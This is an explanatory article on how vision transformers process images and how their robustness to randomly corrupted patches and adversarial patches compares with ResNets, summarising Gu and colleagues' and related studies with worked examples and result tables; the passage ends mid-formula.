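# Attention in Vision Transformers: Robustness to Corrupted Image Patches and Vulnerability to Adversarial Patches

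## How a vision transformer weighs the parts of an image, and how its robustness is tested

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a list of numbers, and mixing those lists through self-attention. Self-attention sets how much each square's list influences every other's. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design. It is almost the same as the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) presented for machine translation, but it uses squares of an image in place of words in a sentence.

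Self-attention computes new weights for every image, so bad patches can affect them. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested patches with noise, blur or similar damage, and patches whose pixels an attacker had optimised. The vision transformers they tested were more robust to the damage than convolutional networks, the older standard in image recognition, but more vulnerable to the attack.

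### From pixels to tokens

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels can be divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. The network multiplies these numbers by a matrix that it learned in training and uses for all patches, which produces a vector called the patch's token.

So far, a token contains no information about where its patch was in the photograph. The network therefore adds a second learned vector to each token, called the position embedding, which is different for each position in the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby positions had similar embeddings after training, although the network starts with no information about which positions are neighbours.

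The network also processes a class token, which doesn't come from any part of the image. It starts as the same learned vector for every image and passes through the network with the 196 patch tokens. A classifier then uses only the final class token to compute a score for each possible class. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) describes the class token as accumulating evidence for the class layer by layer.

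The common small models have twelve layers, each with two steps. Self-attention mixes the 197 tokens, then a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. After each step, a residual connection adds the result to the token's previous value, so earlier content persists. Because the feed-forward step never combines tokens, information from an image patch can reach the class token only through self-attention. If no other token gave a patch any weight, that patch would not affect the prediction.

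### Queries, keys and values

Inside a self-attention step, three learned matrices turn each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. A search through a filing cabinet is a loose analogy, with the query as the search term, the key as the label on a folder and the value as the folder's contents. The better a token's query matches another token's key, the more of that other token's value it receives. In symbols:

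Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in a query. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). Dividing by √d gives the attention scores. The softmax then converts each row of scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1.

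An example with three tokens shows the calculation. Suppose d is 4, the first token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √4 = 2 gives attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The attention weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10), the first token's output is 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third, or roughly (7.6, 3.3).

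The weights sum to 1, so increasing one token's weight reduces the total left for the others. The exponential also makes the weights sensitive to differences between scores. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its weight relative to each other token by about 2.72, and adding 5 multiplies it by about 148.

The formula contains √d because of that sensitivity. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d. With the usual 64 entries, that is a factor of 8. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that scores this large put nearly all the weight on the highest one and shrink the gradients for the rest towards zero, which slows learning.

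The attention scores can be divided by a second number, the attention temperature T, before the softmax. An ordinary model has T = 1. In the example, T = 2 turns the scores into 1, 0.5 and 0 and the weights into about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while T = 0.5 sharpens the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Changing T changes how far the largest weight is above the others, but not the ranking of the tokens. Some papers instead multiply the scores by a scaling factor λ, which is equivalent to setting T = 1/λ.

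A real layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own three matrices. A model with twelve layers and six heads per layer produces 72 tables of attention weights for each image, each 197 by 197.

### The convolutional alternative, and DeiT

A convolutional network, which has no such tables, slides a small grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3, across the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the grid. One layer therefore spreads a pixel's influence only to its immediate neighbours, and that influence needs many layers to cross the image. The experiments usually compare vision transformers with ResNet, a convolutional network with residual connections. The numbers in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are their numbers of layers.

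Self-attention can connect opposite corners of an image in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the distance between the patches that each head combined, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already spanned most of the image while others stayed local. Perhaps more important for robustness, attention weights depend on the image, whereas a convolution's weights are fixed after training. The pixels of a patch affect both what the patch contributes, through its value, and how much weight that contribution gets, through its key.

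The two designs were hard to compare fairly because the first vision transformers overtook ResNets only after training on very large collections, the largest a private set of 303 million images. When trained only on ImageNet, a public set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) closed most of that gap with a better training method. Their DeiT models keep the vision transformer's architecture and are trained only on ImageNet.

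| Model | Token width | Heads | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 192 | 3 | 5 million | 72.2% | ResNet-18 |
| DeiT-small | 384 | 6 | 22 million | 79.8% | ResNet-50 |
| DeiT-base | 768 | 12 | 86 million | 81.8% | – |

The accuracies are for models trained without distillation, an optional method in which a model also learns from a second network's predictions. Gu and colleagues also omitted distillation, and they trained both ResNets with DeiT's recipe so that a difference in robustness would not simply reflect a difference in training.

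### Damage without an attacker

The standard test for accidental damage is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images. These fall into four groups, which are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and changed brightness) and digital (altered contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, for 75 corruptions in all. Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles types of damage that were not in its training data.

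ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to whole images. Gu and colleagues used the same types at the highest severity, level 5, but corrupted only a random selection of each image's 196 patches. They used 10,000 images that both of the models under comparison had classified correctly. *SwordBench* (2026), a more recent study that uses the same corruptions, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object altogether. When only a few patches are corrupted, the rest of the photograph still shows the object, but when all 196 are corrupted, some of the errors may come from images that no longer contain enough information to identify it.

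### Damage with an attacker

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. To test the worst case, an attacker searches for the change that most harms a particular network's performance. The classic attack can change every pixel, but only slightly, say by up to 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, so that a person sees nothing wrong.

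In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change only a small region of the image, but may change it in any way. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, then printed it as a sticker. A standard network recognised a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside the banana. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, used smaller patches, covering about 2% of the pixels, and kept them off the main object. Some of these patches worked across images and positions. Others were optimised for one image and one position, and shifting them by a single pixel restored the original prediction.

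Most experiments on vision transformers use a smaller adversarial patch and give the attacker more knowledge. The patch usually covers exactly one of the model's image patches, which is 256 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image. The attacker optimises the patch separately for each photograph, at a position fixed in advance. The attack is also white-box, so the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Gu and colleagues chose this setting because universal patches like the toaster sticker rarely succeed at such a small size. Their results therefore show what a fully informed attacker can do to a given image, but not how likely a model is to encounter a harmful sticker in the street.

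The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. For a patch it goes like this. Fill the square with random pixels. Compute the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability, with respect to each pixel in the square. Move every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel has left the allowed range, put it back at the nearest allowed value; this is the "projection". Then repeat. As a formula, with p for the patch, α for the step size, L for the loss and Π for the projection:

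pₜ₊₁ = Π( pₜ + α · sign(∇L(pₜ)) )

For a faint whole-image change only the allowed range differs. (The method climbs the loss, despite the name. It is descent on the loss with its sign flipped.)

Gu and colleagues ran 10,000 steps per patch, while Lovisotto and colleagues ran 250 larger ones. Cutting the search to a single step gives the older fast gradient sign method, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports turned out to understate how vulnerable networks are. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the longer search was reliable. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But their tests used faint changes to small images, and they did not rule out rare points with much higher loss that the search had missed. A failed attack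 is therefore only indirect evidence that a model is robust.

### Fooling rate and robust accuracy

Most results use one of two measures, which are calculated on different sets of images. To calculate the fooling rate, Gu and colleagues first collect images that both models under comparison classify correctly when clean. A model's fooling rate is the share of these images that it misclassifies after the perturbation, so lower is better. Lovisotto and colleagues report robust accuracy, which is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, so higher is better.

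Subtracting the attack success rate from 100% does not give robust accuracy, because robust accuracy also counts the mistakes a model makes with no attacker present. The ResNet-50 that Lovisotto and colleagues tested was right on 80.6% of their 1,000 clean images, so it had 19.4% wrong before any attack. If a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack flips 30% of the images it had right, its robust accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, not 70%, assuming the attack never corrects a mistake by accident.

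Even that conversion is only approximate for published fooling rates. Keeping only images that both models classify correctly removes those that only one of them could classify, which are probably harder and may be more easily misclassified under attack. Patch position and number of steps also usually differ between papers. Comparing models within one paper is much safer than comparing numbers across papers.

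### Maps of attention and sensitivity

Researchers mostly use two kinds of map to see which parts of an image support a prediction. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the first, attention rollout, for language models. This method averages the attention weights of all heads in each layer, then averages the result with the identity matrix to account for the residual connection. Multiplying the resulting matrices across all layers gives an estimate of how much each image patch contributes to the class token.

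A gradient map shows the pixels where a tiny change would most affect the predicted class's score. It can be computed for any network, including ResNets, by taking the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel and summing the absolute values over the three colour channels.

Both maps show where weight or sensitivity lies, but neither proves why the network made its prediction. Rollout leaves out the values and the feed-forward steps, and it gives the same map for every class, according to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model, blanking out words one at a time to measure their importance. The correlation between a word's importance and its weight was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a different model and task, with importance measured by input gradients,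 rollout's correlation was only 0.13.

Gradient maps can miss the known cause of an error. Brown and colleagues had proposed that adversarial patches work by being far more conspicuous to a network than real objects are. Karmon and colleagues tested this idea on a convolutional network by adding up the gradient steps that would undo the error. In some images, including one misclassified as an iPod and another as a tree frog, the resulting map highlighted little of the patch, even though the patch was the only change to the image.

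## Corrupted patches against adversarial patches: the measured contrast

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) recounts that the first robustness tests of vision transformers perturbed whole images, and that in several of them the transformers were harder to fool than convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues instead perturbed individual image patches, and found that which type of model was more robust depended on whether the damage was random or designed by an attacker.

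### Matching the models

Two networks can differ in robustness because of their architecture, size, training data or some detail of their training. Early work often failed to separate these causes. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, many early claims came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

Gu and colleagues found a less obvious confound in BiT, a family of pre-trained ResNets that uses two techniques absent from standard ResNets and DeiT. Weight standardisation rescales the weights of each convolutional filter to mean 0 and variance 1. Group normalisation rescales a layer's outputs within groups of channels, separately for each image, whereas a standard ResNet uses averages over a whole batch of images. BiT's designers added both to improve performance, so one would not expect them to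 decide the result of a robustness comparison.

Two training techniques can together roughly double the fooling rate of a network that contains no attention. In a supplement titled *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, Gu and colleagues trained several versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and attacked each with a single adversarial patch. The plain network had a fooling rate of 35.9%. Weight standardisation alone raised it to 51.3%, group normalisation alone to 52.6%, and the two together to 71.1%. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.0% and 93.8%. Changing the input size from 32 to 48 or 64 pixels had a smaller effect, with fooling rates of 42.2% and 39.2%.

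Gu and colleagues trained both ResNets with DeiT's recipe for the main comparison. ResNet-50 reached 78.8% accuracy with 25 million parameters, about a percentage point below the slightly smaller DeiT-small. ResNet-18 and DeiT-tiny are less closely matched. ResNet-18 reached 69.4% with 12 million parameters, nearly three points below DeiT-tiny, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

The matched models still differ in one way, which is that standard ResNets normalise over a batch of images while DeiT normalises each token separately. Changing only the normalisation moved the fooling rate by 17 points on CIFAR-10, so this difference could explain some of the gap between DeiT and ResNet. Gu and colleagues did not report results for a ResNet with DeiT's kind of normalisation, which would have settled the question.

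### The fooling rates

The table gives the main results in percent. The second column shows how much of the image the perturbation covers.

| Perturbed patches | Share of image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 16% | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted | 49% | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| 160 corrupted | 82% | 43.4 | 22.1 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
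| 196 corrupted | 100% | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial | 0.5% | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial | 1.0% | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 3 adversarial | 1.5% | 77.1 | 99.9 | 90.0 | 99.9 |
| 4 adversarial | 2.0% | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

Random corruption of a few patches, say four, hardly affects either architecture, but a difference emerges as more patches are corrupted. With about half the image corrupted, DeiT-small misclassifies 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassifies 18.2%. In both pairs of models, the gap is widest at 160 patches, at about 21 percentage points. When all 196 patches are corrupted, it shrinks to 11 points for the larger pair and 5 for the smaller. This narrowing makes sense if part of DeiT's advantage comes from relying on the remaining clean patches, since none are left at that point. Gu and colleagues offer the same explanation, based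 on attention maps in which corrupted patches receive little weight.

Gu and colleagues found that DeiT had a lower fooling rate than ResNet across corruption types and severities, and also when they corrupted larger blocks instead of scattered 16-by-16 squares. However, DeiT-small still fails on well over a third of the fully corrupted images, and *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023) reports that even transformers designed for robustness lost more than 15% in accuracy on corrupted images.

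The order reverses under attack. A single adversarial patch fools DeiT-small on 61.5% of the images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. One adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image does more harm to both DeiT models than severe corruption of the whole image, whereas the whole-image corruption does more harm to both ResNets.

A second patch also helps the attacker more than an independent second try would. If each patch had the same independent chance of success, two patches would fool ResNet-50 on about 52% of the images and DeiT-small on about 85%. The measured rates are 59.3% and 95.4%. Four patches fool DeiT-small on every image and ResNet-50 on all but 12.8%, which leaves little to compare.

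The imperfect match in accuracy might explain some of DeiT-tiny's advantage on corrupted patches. ResNet-18 is the less accurate model of its pair, and a less accurate model may have more images that it classifies correctly only by a narrow margin, which would raise its fooling rate under any perturbation. This cannot explain DeiT-tiny's disadvantage under attack, because it would make ResNet-18 the more vulnerable model.

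### Where the patch sits

Each one-patch rate is an average over all 196 grid positions and 19,600 attacked images, which is consistent with 100 photographs attacked once at every position. The rate for any single position is therefore uncertain by about 10 points either way, but the pattern across the grid is clear enough.

On ResNet-50 the fooling rate ranges from 9% in one corner to 48% near the centre. On DeiT-small it ranges from 42% to 78%, so DeiT-small's safest position is almost as exposed as ResNet-50's worst. Gu and colleagues describe the ResNet rates as clustered in the centre and the DeiT rates as similar everywhere. The description of DeiT is a little too strong, because DeiT-small's rates are much more even than ResNet-50's but still higher in the centre than in the corners. In the supplement's map for DeiT-small, the 16 central positions average 73% and the 16 corner positions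 (a two-by-two block in each corner) average 58%. The same averages for ResNet-50 are 42% and 18%.

Many ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle, so a patch in the centre might do more damage simply because it covers the object. To test this explanation, Gu and colleagues collected one set of images with the main object in a corner and another with it exactly in the centre. They attacked ResNet-18 on the corner images and DeiT-tiny on the centred ones.

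On ResNet-18 the centre remained the most vulnerable area even though the objects were elsewhere. Gu and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the architecture rather than the data, and suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's neurons than corner pixels do. However, moving the objects narrowed the gap between the central and corner positions from 28 points to 16. The averages were 53% and 25% on ordinary images, and 56% and 40% on the corner images. Both the architecture and the content of the images therefore seem to matter.

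DeiT-tiny, on the other hand, was nearly as vulnerable in the corners as in the middle, with averages of 70% and 77%, even on images that should have favoured the centre. An attacker who can only reach the background of a photograph therefore loses little effectiveness against DeiT. Gu and colleagues conjecture that this follows from self-attention, in which every patch interacts with every other regardless of position.

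### Moving the patch by one pixel, or by sixteen

Gu and colleagues repeated Karmon and colleagues' one-pixel test on both architectures, and added longer shifts. They optimised a patch at one position, moved it without any further optimisation, and measured how often it still fooled the model. These are the fooling rates in percent:

| Shift | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
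| 1 pixel | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 pixels | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 32 pixels | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |

Shifting the adversarial patch by one pixel makes it ineffective on all four models. On DeiT, shifts of 16 or 32 pixels preserve much more of its effect, but on both ResNets the fooling rate stays below 1% regardless of the shift.

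The way DeiT builds its tokens accounts for this. After a shift of 16 pixels, the adversarial patch fills the neighbouring square of the grid. The network multiplies the same 768 numbers by the same matrix, so it gets the same token except for the position embedding. After a shift of one pixel, it multiplies each number by a different row of the matrix, and a strip of the patch falls into the next square. The resulting tokens can be quite different from the one the attacker optimised. A ResNet has no such grid. From the first layer on, its filters mix the patch with the surrounding pixels, which change with any shift.

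DeiT-small's fooling rate is 61.5% when the attacker optimises the patch for its actual position and 8.4% when the patch has moved one square over, so most of the effect is lost even with perfect alignment. DeiT-tiny keeps nearly half of its fooling rate. Gu and colleagues call the aligned patches "highly effective" after the move, which holds in comparison with ResNet. Larger patches keep more of their effect when moved. With a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, a 16-pixel shift left fooling rates of 34.5% on DeiT-small and 54% on DeiT-tiny, against less than 6% on ResNet-50. A 4-pixel shift of the same patch cut DeiT-small's rate to about 5%.

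A second experiment shows that DeiT can also be fooled by patches that do not line up with its grid. Gu and colleagues placed the patch at a random position and then optimised it there. A 16-by-16 square that is off the grid covers parts of up to four image patches and fills none of them, so the attacker controls only some of the pixels that make up each affected token. DeiT-small's fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, but DeiT was still more vulnerable than ResNet.

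The two results apply to different practical situations. Someone who edits a digital file knows the patch's exact position and can optimise for it, on the grid or off it. A printed sticker filmed from a changing distance will almost never appear in the image where its designer planned. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* makes this point about the one-pixel result and argues that a realistic attack on vision transformers needs patches that tolerate misalignment.

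### Fainter, targeted and faster attacks

The patches in the main experiment are often plainly visible. Gu and colleagues also tried patches that a person would not notice, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Size of faint patch | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 11.2 |
| 32 × 32 | 20.9 | 38.7 | 26.0 | 46.8 |
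| 112 × 112 | 98.3 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |

DeiT is the more vulnerable architecture in every row, but the gap is small in the first. When the attacker cannot use extreme pixel values, a single patch fools DeiT-small on 4.1% of the images instead of 61.5%, and its disadvantage against ResNet-50 shrinks to about one percentage point. DeiT's weakness to a single patch is therefore mostly a weakness to large, visible changes. With four times the area, faint changes are enough to widen the gap again. As visible patches grow, DeiT's fooling rate stays above ResNet's until both reach 100%.

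An attacker may also want a particular wrong answer. Gu and colleagues picked a random target class for each image and optimised one patch to produce it. This is harder, and all the success rates fell, to 7.4% for ResNet-50, 24.9% for DeiT-small, 15.4% for ResNet-18 and 32.3% for DeiT-tiny. The ratio between the architectures grew. Attacks fool DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50 when any mistake counts, and more than three times as often when the model must predict the chosen class.

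They then counted how many optimisation steps a successful attack needed. The average was 65 on DeiT-tiny against 342 on ResNet-18, and 294 on DeiT-small against 455 on ResNet-50. These averages exclude the images on which the attack failed, so they probably understate how much harder ResNet is to attack. An attack that stopped after 100 steps would miss many of ResNet's failures and relatively few of DeiT-tiny's, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The budget of 10,000 steps is far above all four averages, so the gap in the main table is unlikely to result from stopping too early.

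### Other images and other models

Each of these patches is tailored to one photograph and one network. When Gu and colleagues pasted a finished 16-by-16-pixel patch into other photographs, it fooled the same network on 2.1% to 6.4% of them. On a different network, the rate never exceeded 2.2%. Patches of 112 by 112 pixels transferred somewhat better, with rates of up to 21.5% across images and about 5% to 12% across networks. An attacker with full white-box control of a quarter of the image can fool either DeiT model every time.

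The appearance of the patches also depends on the task. A patch that Gu and colleagues optimised for one image looked like noise. When they optimised a patch to work across a set of images and at all positions, it contained recognisable parts of the target object, for both ResNet and DeiT.

An attacker without access to the network's weights has to rely on this kind of transfer, where the ranking of the architectures can reverse. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested ten classifiers on ten patches that other researchers had optimised against three older convolutional networks. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9%, while that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the original design, fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%. When they added mild noise to the patched images, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped to between 12% and 20% and ViT-B/16's to between 63% and 68%. They give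 no figures for noise alone, so it is unknown how much of the drop the patches caused.

This is compatible with the white-box result. One of the three networks used to make the patches was ResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-50, and none was a transformer. Kumar and Agarwal also did not match their models, and ViT-B/16 is more than three times the size of ResNet-50. Their test does show that vision transformers are not weaker against every kind of adversarial patch.

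Transformers can also be vulnerable to adversarial patches transferred from other models. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested realistic patches on four variants of the vision transformer and found success rates from 40% to over 99%, depending on how each model had been pre-trained. The variants have broadly the same architecture, so this spread is another reason to distrust comparisons that don't control for training.

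### How far the comparison reaches

Independent work supports the white-box half of the contrast. *Patch-Fool* (2022), which uses a different patch attack, found that DeiT-small's robust accuracy under a single perturbed patch was about 16 points below ResNet-50's. It also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, made both DeiT-tiny and ResNet-18 more robust, but DeiT-tiny was still less robust than ResNet-18 for the same number of perturbed patches.

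In a third matched comparison, Bai and colleagues (2021) also gave DeiT-small and ResNet-50 the same training. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises their results: the two models were equally robust to whole-image attacks and to an attack with patches of texture, but DeiT was still more robust to corrupted images. The advantage on natural damage has therefore appeared in two matched studies, while the disadvantage under attack seems to depend on the attack. It appears when an attacker optimises the individual pixels of a small patch, but Bai and colleagues did not find it with texture.

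More recent studies, including those from 2025 and 2026, mostly address related questions and do not repeat the matched experiment on current models, so the numbers still come from small networks of 2021. The main table leaves out DeiT-base, and many vision transformers now in use are even larger than that model.

ResNet is also an old baseline that copes poorly with missing information. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tested models on images with randomly dropped patches. At the heaviest level, ResNet-50 classified about 1% of the images correctly, compared with 77% for a small vision transformer and 58% for the smallest ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network. Dropping a patch differs from blurring it or adding noise to it, but a modern convolutional network might well close much of the gap that Gu and colleagues measured on corrupted patches.

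The last limit is that the corruption test averages over random damage, while the attack searches for something close to the worst case. This difference between the tests accounts for some of the gap between 1.8% and 61.5%, and it would produce a gap for any classifier. ResNet-50 also shows one, between 3.7% and 30.6%. An intermediate test would help, such as one that applies many random corruptions to the same patch of the same image and keeps only the worst. Gu and colleagues report no such test, and *Vision Transformers* still lists a comparison of adversarial patches with random noise as future work.

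## How attention comes to discount corrupted patches, and when it does not

Gu and colleagues attribute DeiT's lower fooling rates on corrupted patches to self-attention, which they say gives those patches so little weight that they barely affect the prediction. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, had already suggested that attention makes vision transformers more robust by helping them use context from across the image. Attention can discount corrupted patches, but its arithmetic does not guarantee that it will, and later experiments found that a few noisy patches can disrupt the attention of even robust models.

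### From a damaged patch to a small weight

Suppose strong noise covers one patch of a dog's head. The network multiplies the patch's pixels by the usual matrix, but the resulting token and its key are unlike those the clean patch would have produced. In a trained network, the class token's query tends to match the keys of patches that help with classification, and it will probably match a key made from noise less well. The softmax turns the lower attention score into a smaller weight, so the damaged patch's value makes up less of the mixture that the class token receives.

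For example, suppose four patches show the head and each has an attention score of 2. If we ignore the rest of the image, each has a weight of 0.25. If noise lowers one patch's score to 0, its weight drops to 0.04 and the other three rise to 0.32 each, so the intact patches supply 96% of the mixture. The same can happen between patch tokens, so that a damaged patch contributes little to its neighbours. The damaged patch's own token also takes in content from its neighbours, although the residual connection preserves some of the noise.

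The formula does not inherently favour clean patches. If the noise had raised the score from 2 to 4, the damaged patch would have had a weight of 0.71. Whether noise raises or lowers a patch's score depends on the learned matrices, which are trained only to classify the training images correctly. Discounting also works by shifting weight to intact patches, so it cannot help much when every patch is equally damaged.

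If discounting is learned, the same architecture should cope better or worse with damage depending on its training. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared two versions of DeiT-small on ImageNet-C using mean corruption error, the benchmark's standard score. Lower is better, and 100 is the error level of AlexNet, an older network. The ordinary DeiT-small scored 54.6. A version trained on ImageNet pictures in altered artistic styles, without the usual random changes to the training images, scored 84.0, worse than the 76.7 of an ordinary ResNet-50.

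Less drastic changes in training also affect robustness. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, lowered a small vision transformer's corruption error from 63.5 to 57.1 by switching to DeiT's training recipe. That recipe includes CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and so trains the model on images with regions that don't belong. *MixPro* (2023), another way of mixing training images, made DeiT-small more accurate at every level of occlusion tested. These results show that tolerance of damage depends on training, but not how much of that tolerance comes from attention.

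### Attention maps under corruption

Gu and colleagues used attention maps to check whether DeiT discounts corrupted patches. Its rollout maps gave little weight to corrupted patches that covered the main object, and when the corrupted patches were in the background, most of the weight stayed on the object. Rollout does not work on ResNet, so they averaged its feature maps over all channels and laid the result over the photograph. These maps looked almost the same with and without corruption, and they concluded that ResNet treats corrupted patches as normal ones.

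The comparison is only qualitative. Rollout follows attention weights, while a feature map shows the strength of a network's internal responses, so an unchanged ResNet map does not prove that the corrupted patches influenced ResNet's decision. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no visualisation tool for comparing the two architectures fairly. Gradient maps did not help, because a few corrupted patches barely change them and widespread corruption makes them too noisy to interpret. For DeiT alone, they could have measured the average attention weight on a patch before and after corrupting it, but they did not report this.

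Lower attention weights may also be unnecessary to explain the result. With 32 of 196 patches corrupted, 84% of the image is still clean, so a network that weighted all patches equally would also get most of its evidence from clean ones. A more direct test would corrupt the patches while holding the attention weights at their values for the clean image. If the error rate were higher than when the weights could change, the change in attention must have been helping.

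### Removing patches altogether

Naseer and colleagues tested a simpler kind of damage. They blacked out randomly chosen patches by setting their pixels to zero, then measured accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. With half the patches blacked out, DeiT-small classified 70% of the images correctly, about ten points below its usual accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. With 90% of the patches blacked out, the larger DeiT-base classified 37% correctly.

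The networks' internal representations differed in the same way. When Naseer and colleagues compared each image's final features before and after removing half its patches, the correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-base's class token and 0.13 for ResNet-50's features. DeiT's success shows that the remaining patches contain enough information to identify many objects, so missing information alone cannot explain ResNet-50's collapse. The black squares probably also hurt ResNet-50 by adding sharp edges that its filters respond to.

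The attention maps in this experiment are better evidence of discounting than Gu and colleagues' examples because they average over the whole validation set. Naseer and colleagues applied the same mask to every image and mapped DeiT-base's attention weights layer by layer. The early layers spread attention over the whole image, including the black squares, while the later layers concentrated it on the remaining patches. In a related test, they shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 image. DeiT-small classified 62.9% of these images correctly, while ResNet-50 classified only 5.4% correctly.

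However, black patches may be unusually easy to discount because they all contain the same pixels. Their initial tokens differ only in the position embedding, so the model can learn a single response to all of them. Noise and blur, by contrast, produce a different token in every patch. Tolerance of missing patches is still useful, and some provable defences against adversarial patches rely on it.

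Naseer and colleagues also varied the shape of the missing areas. The transformers kept their lead when the black squares did not line up with the model's grid, so alignment cannot be the only reason for it. The lead shrank considerably when the squares were 56 pixels wide, perhaps because squares that large often remove everything that identifies the object. When the researchers blacked out individual pixels instead, accuracy was generally lower than for the same amount of damage in whole patches. Discounting would predict this, since scattered pixels damage every patch and leave no intact ones to receive the attention weight.

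### Attention as grouping

Zhou and colleagues propose that self-attention also reduces noise by grouping similar tokens. This could work because averaging cancels out some of the noise. If 16 tokens show the same surface, each with independent noise, their average has a quarter as much noise as any one of them. A noisy token would not have to lose weight for this to work, as long as the other tokens in its group have different errors.

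Zhou and colleagues looked for groups of tokens by calculating the dot product of every pair after each layer. If the tokens form a few tight clusters, the table of dot products has only a few large eigenvalues, which are numbers that measure how much of the table each independent pattern accounts for. The number of large eigenvalues therefore estimates the number of clusters. When they fed random noise into a small vision transformer, the number of clusters and the strength of the noise fell together over the middle layers. In ResNet-50, the noise fell mainly where the network reduces its resolution, and more of it remained at the end than in the transformer.

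They also give a mathematical argument, based on a principle called the information bottleneck. The aim is to turn a noisy input X into a code Z that discards as much of X as possible but keeps what is relevant to the clean version, X′. Formally, the best code minimises

I(X, Z) − I(Z, X′)

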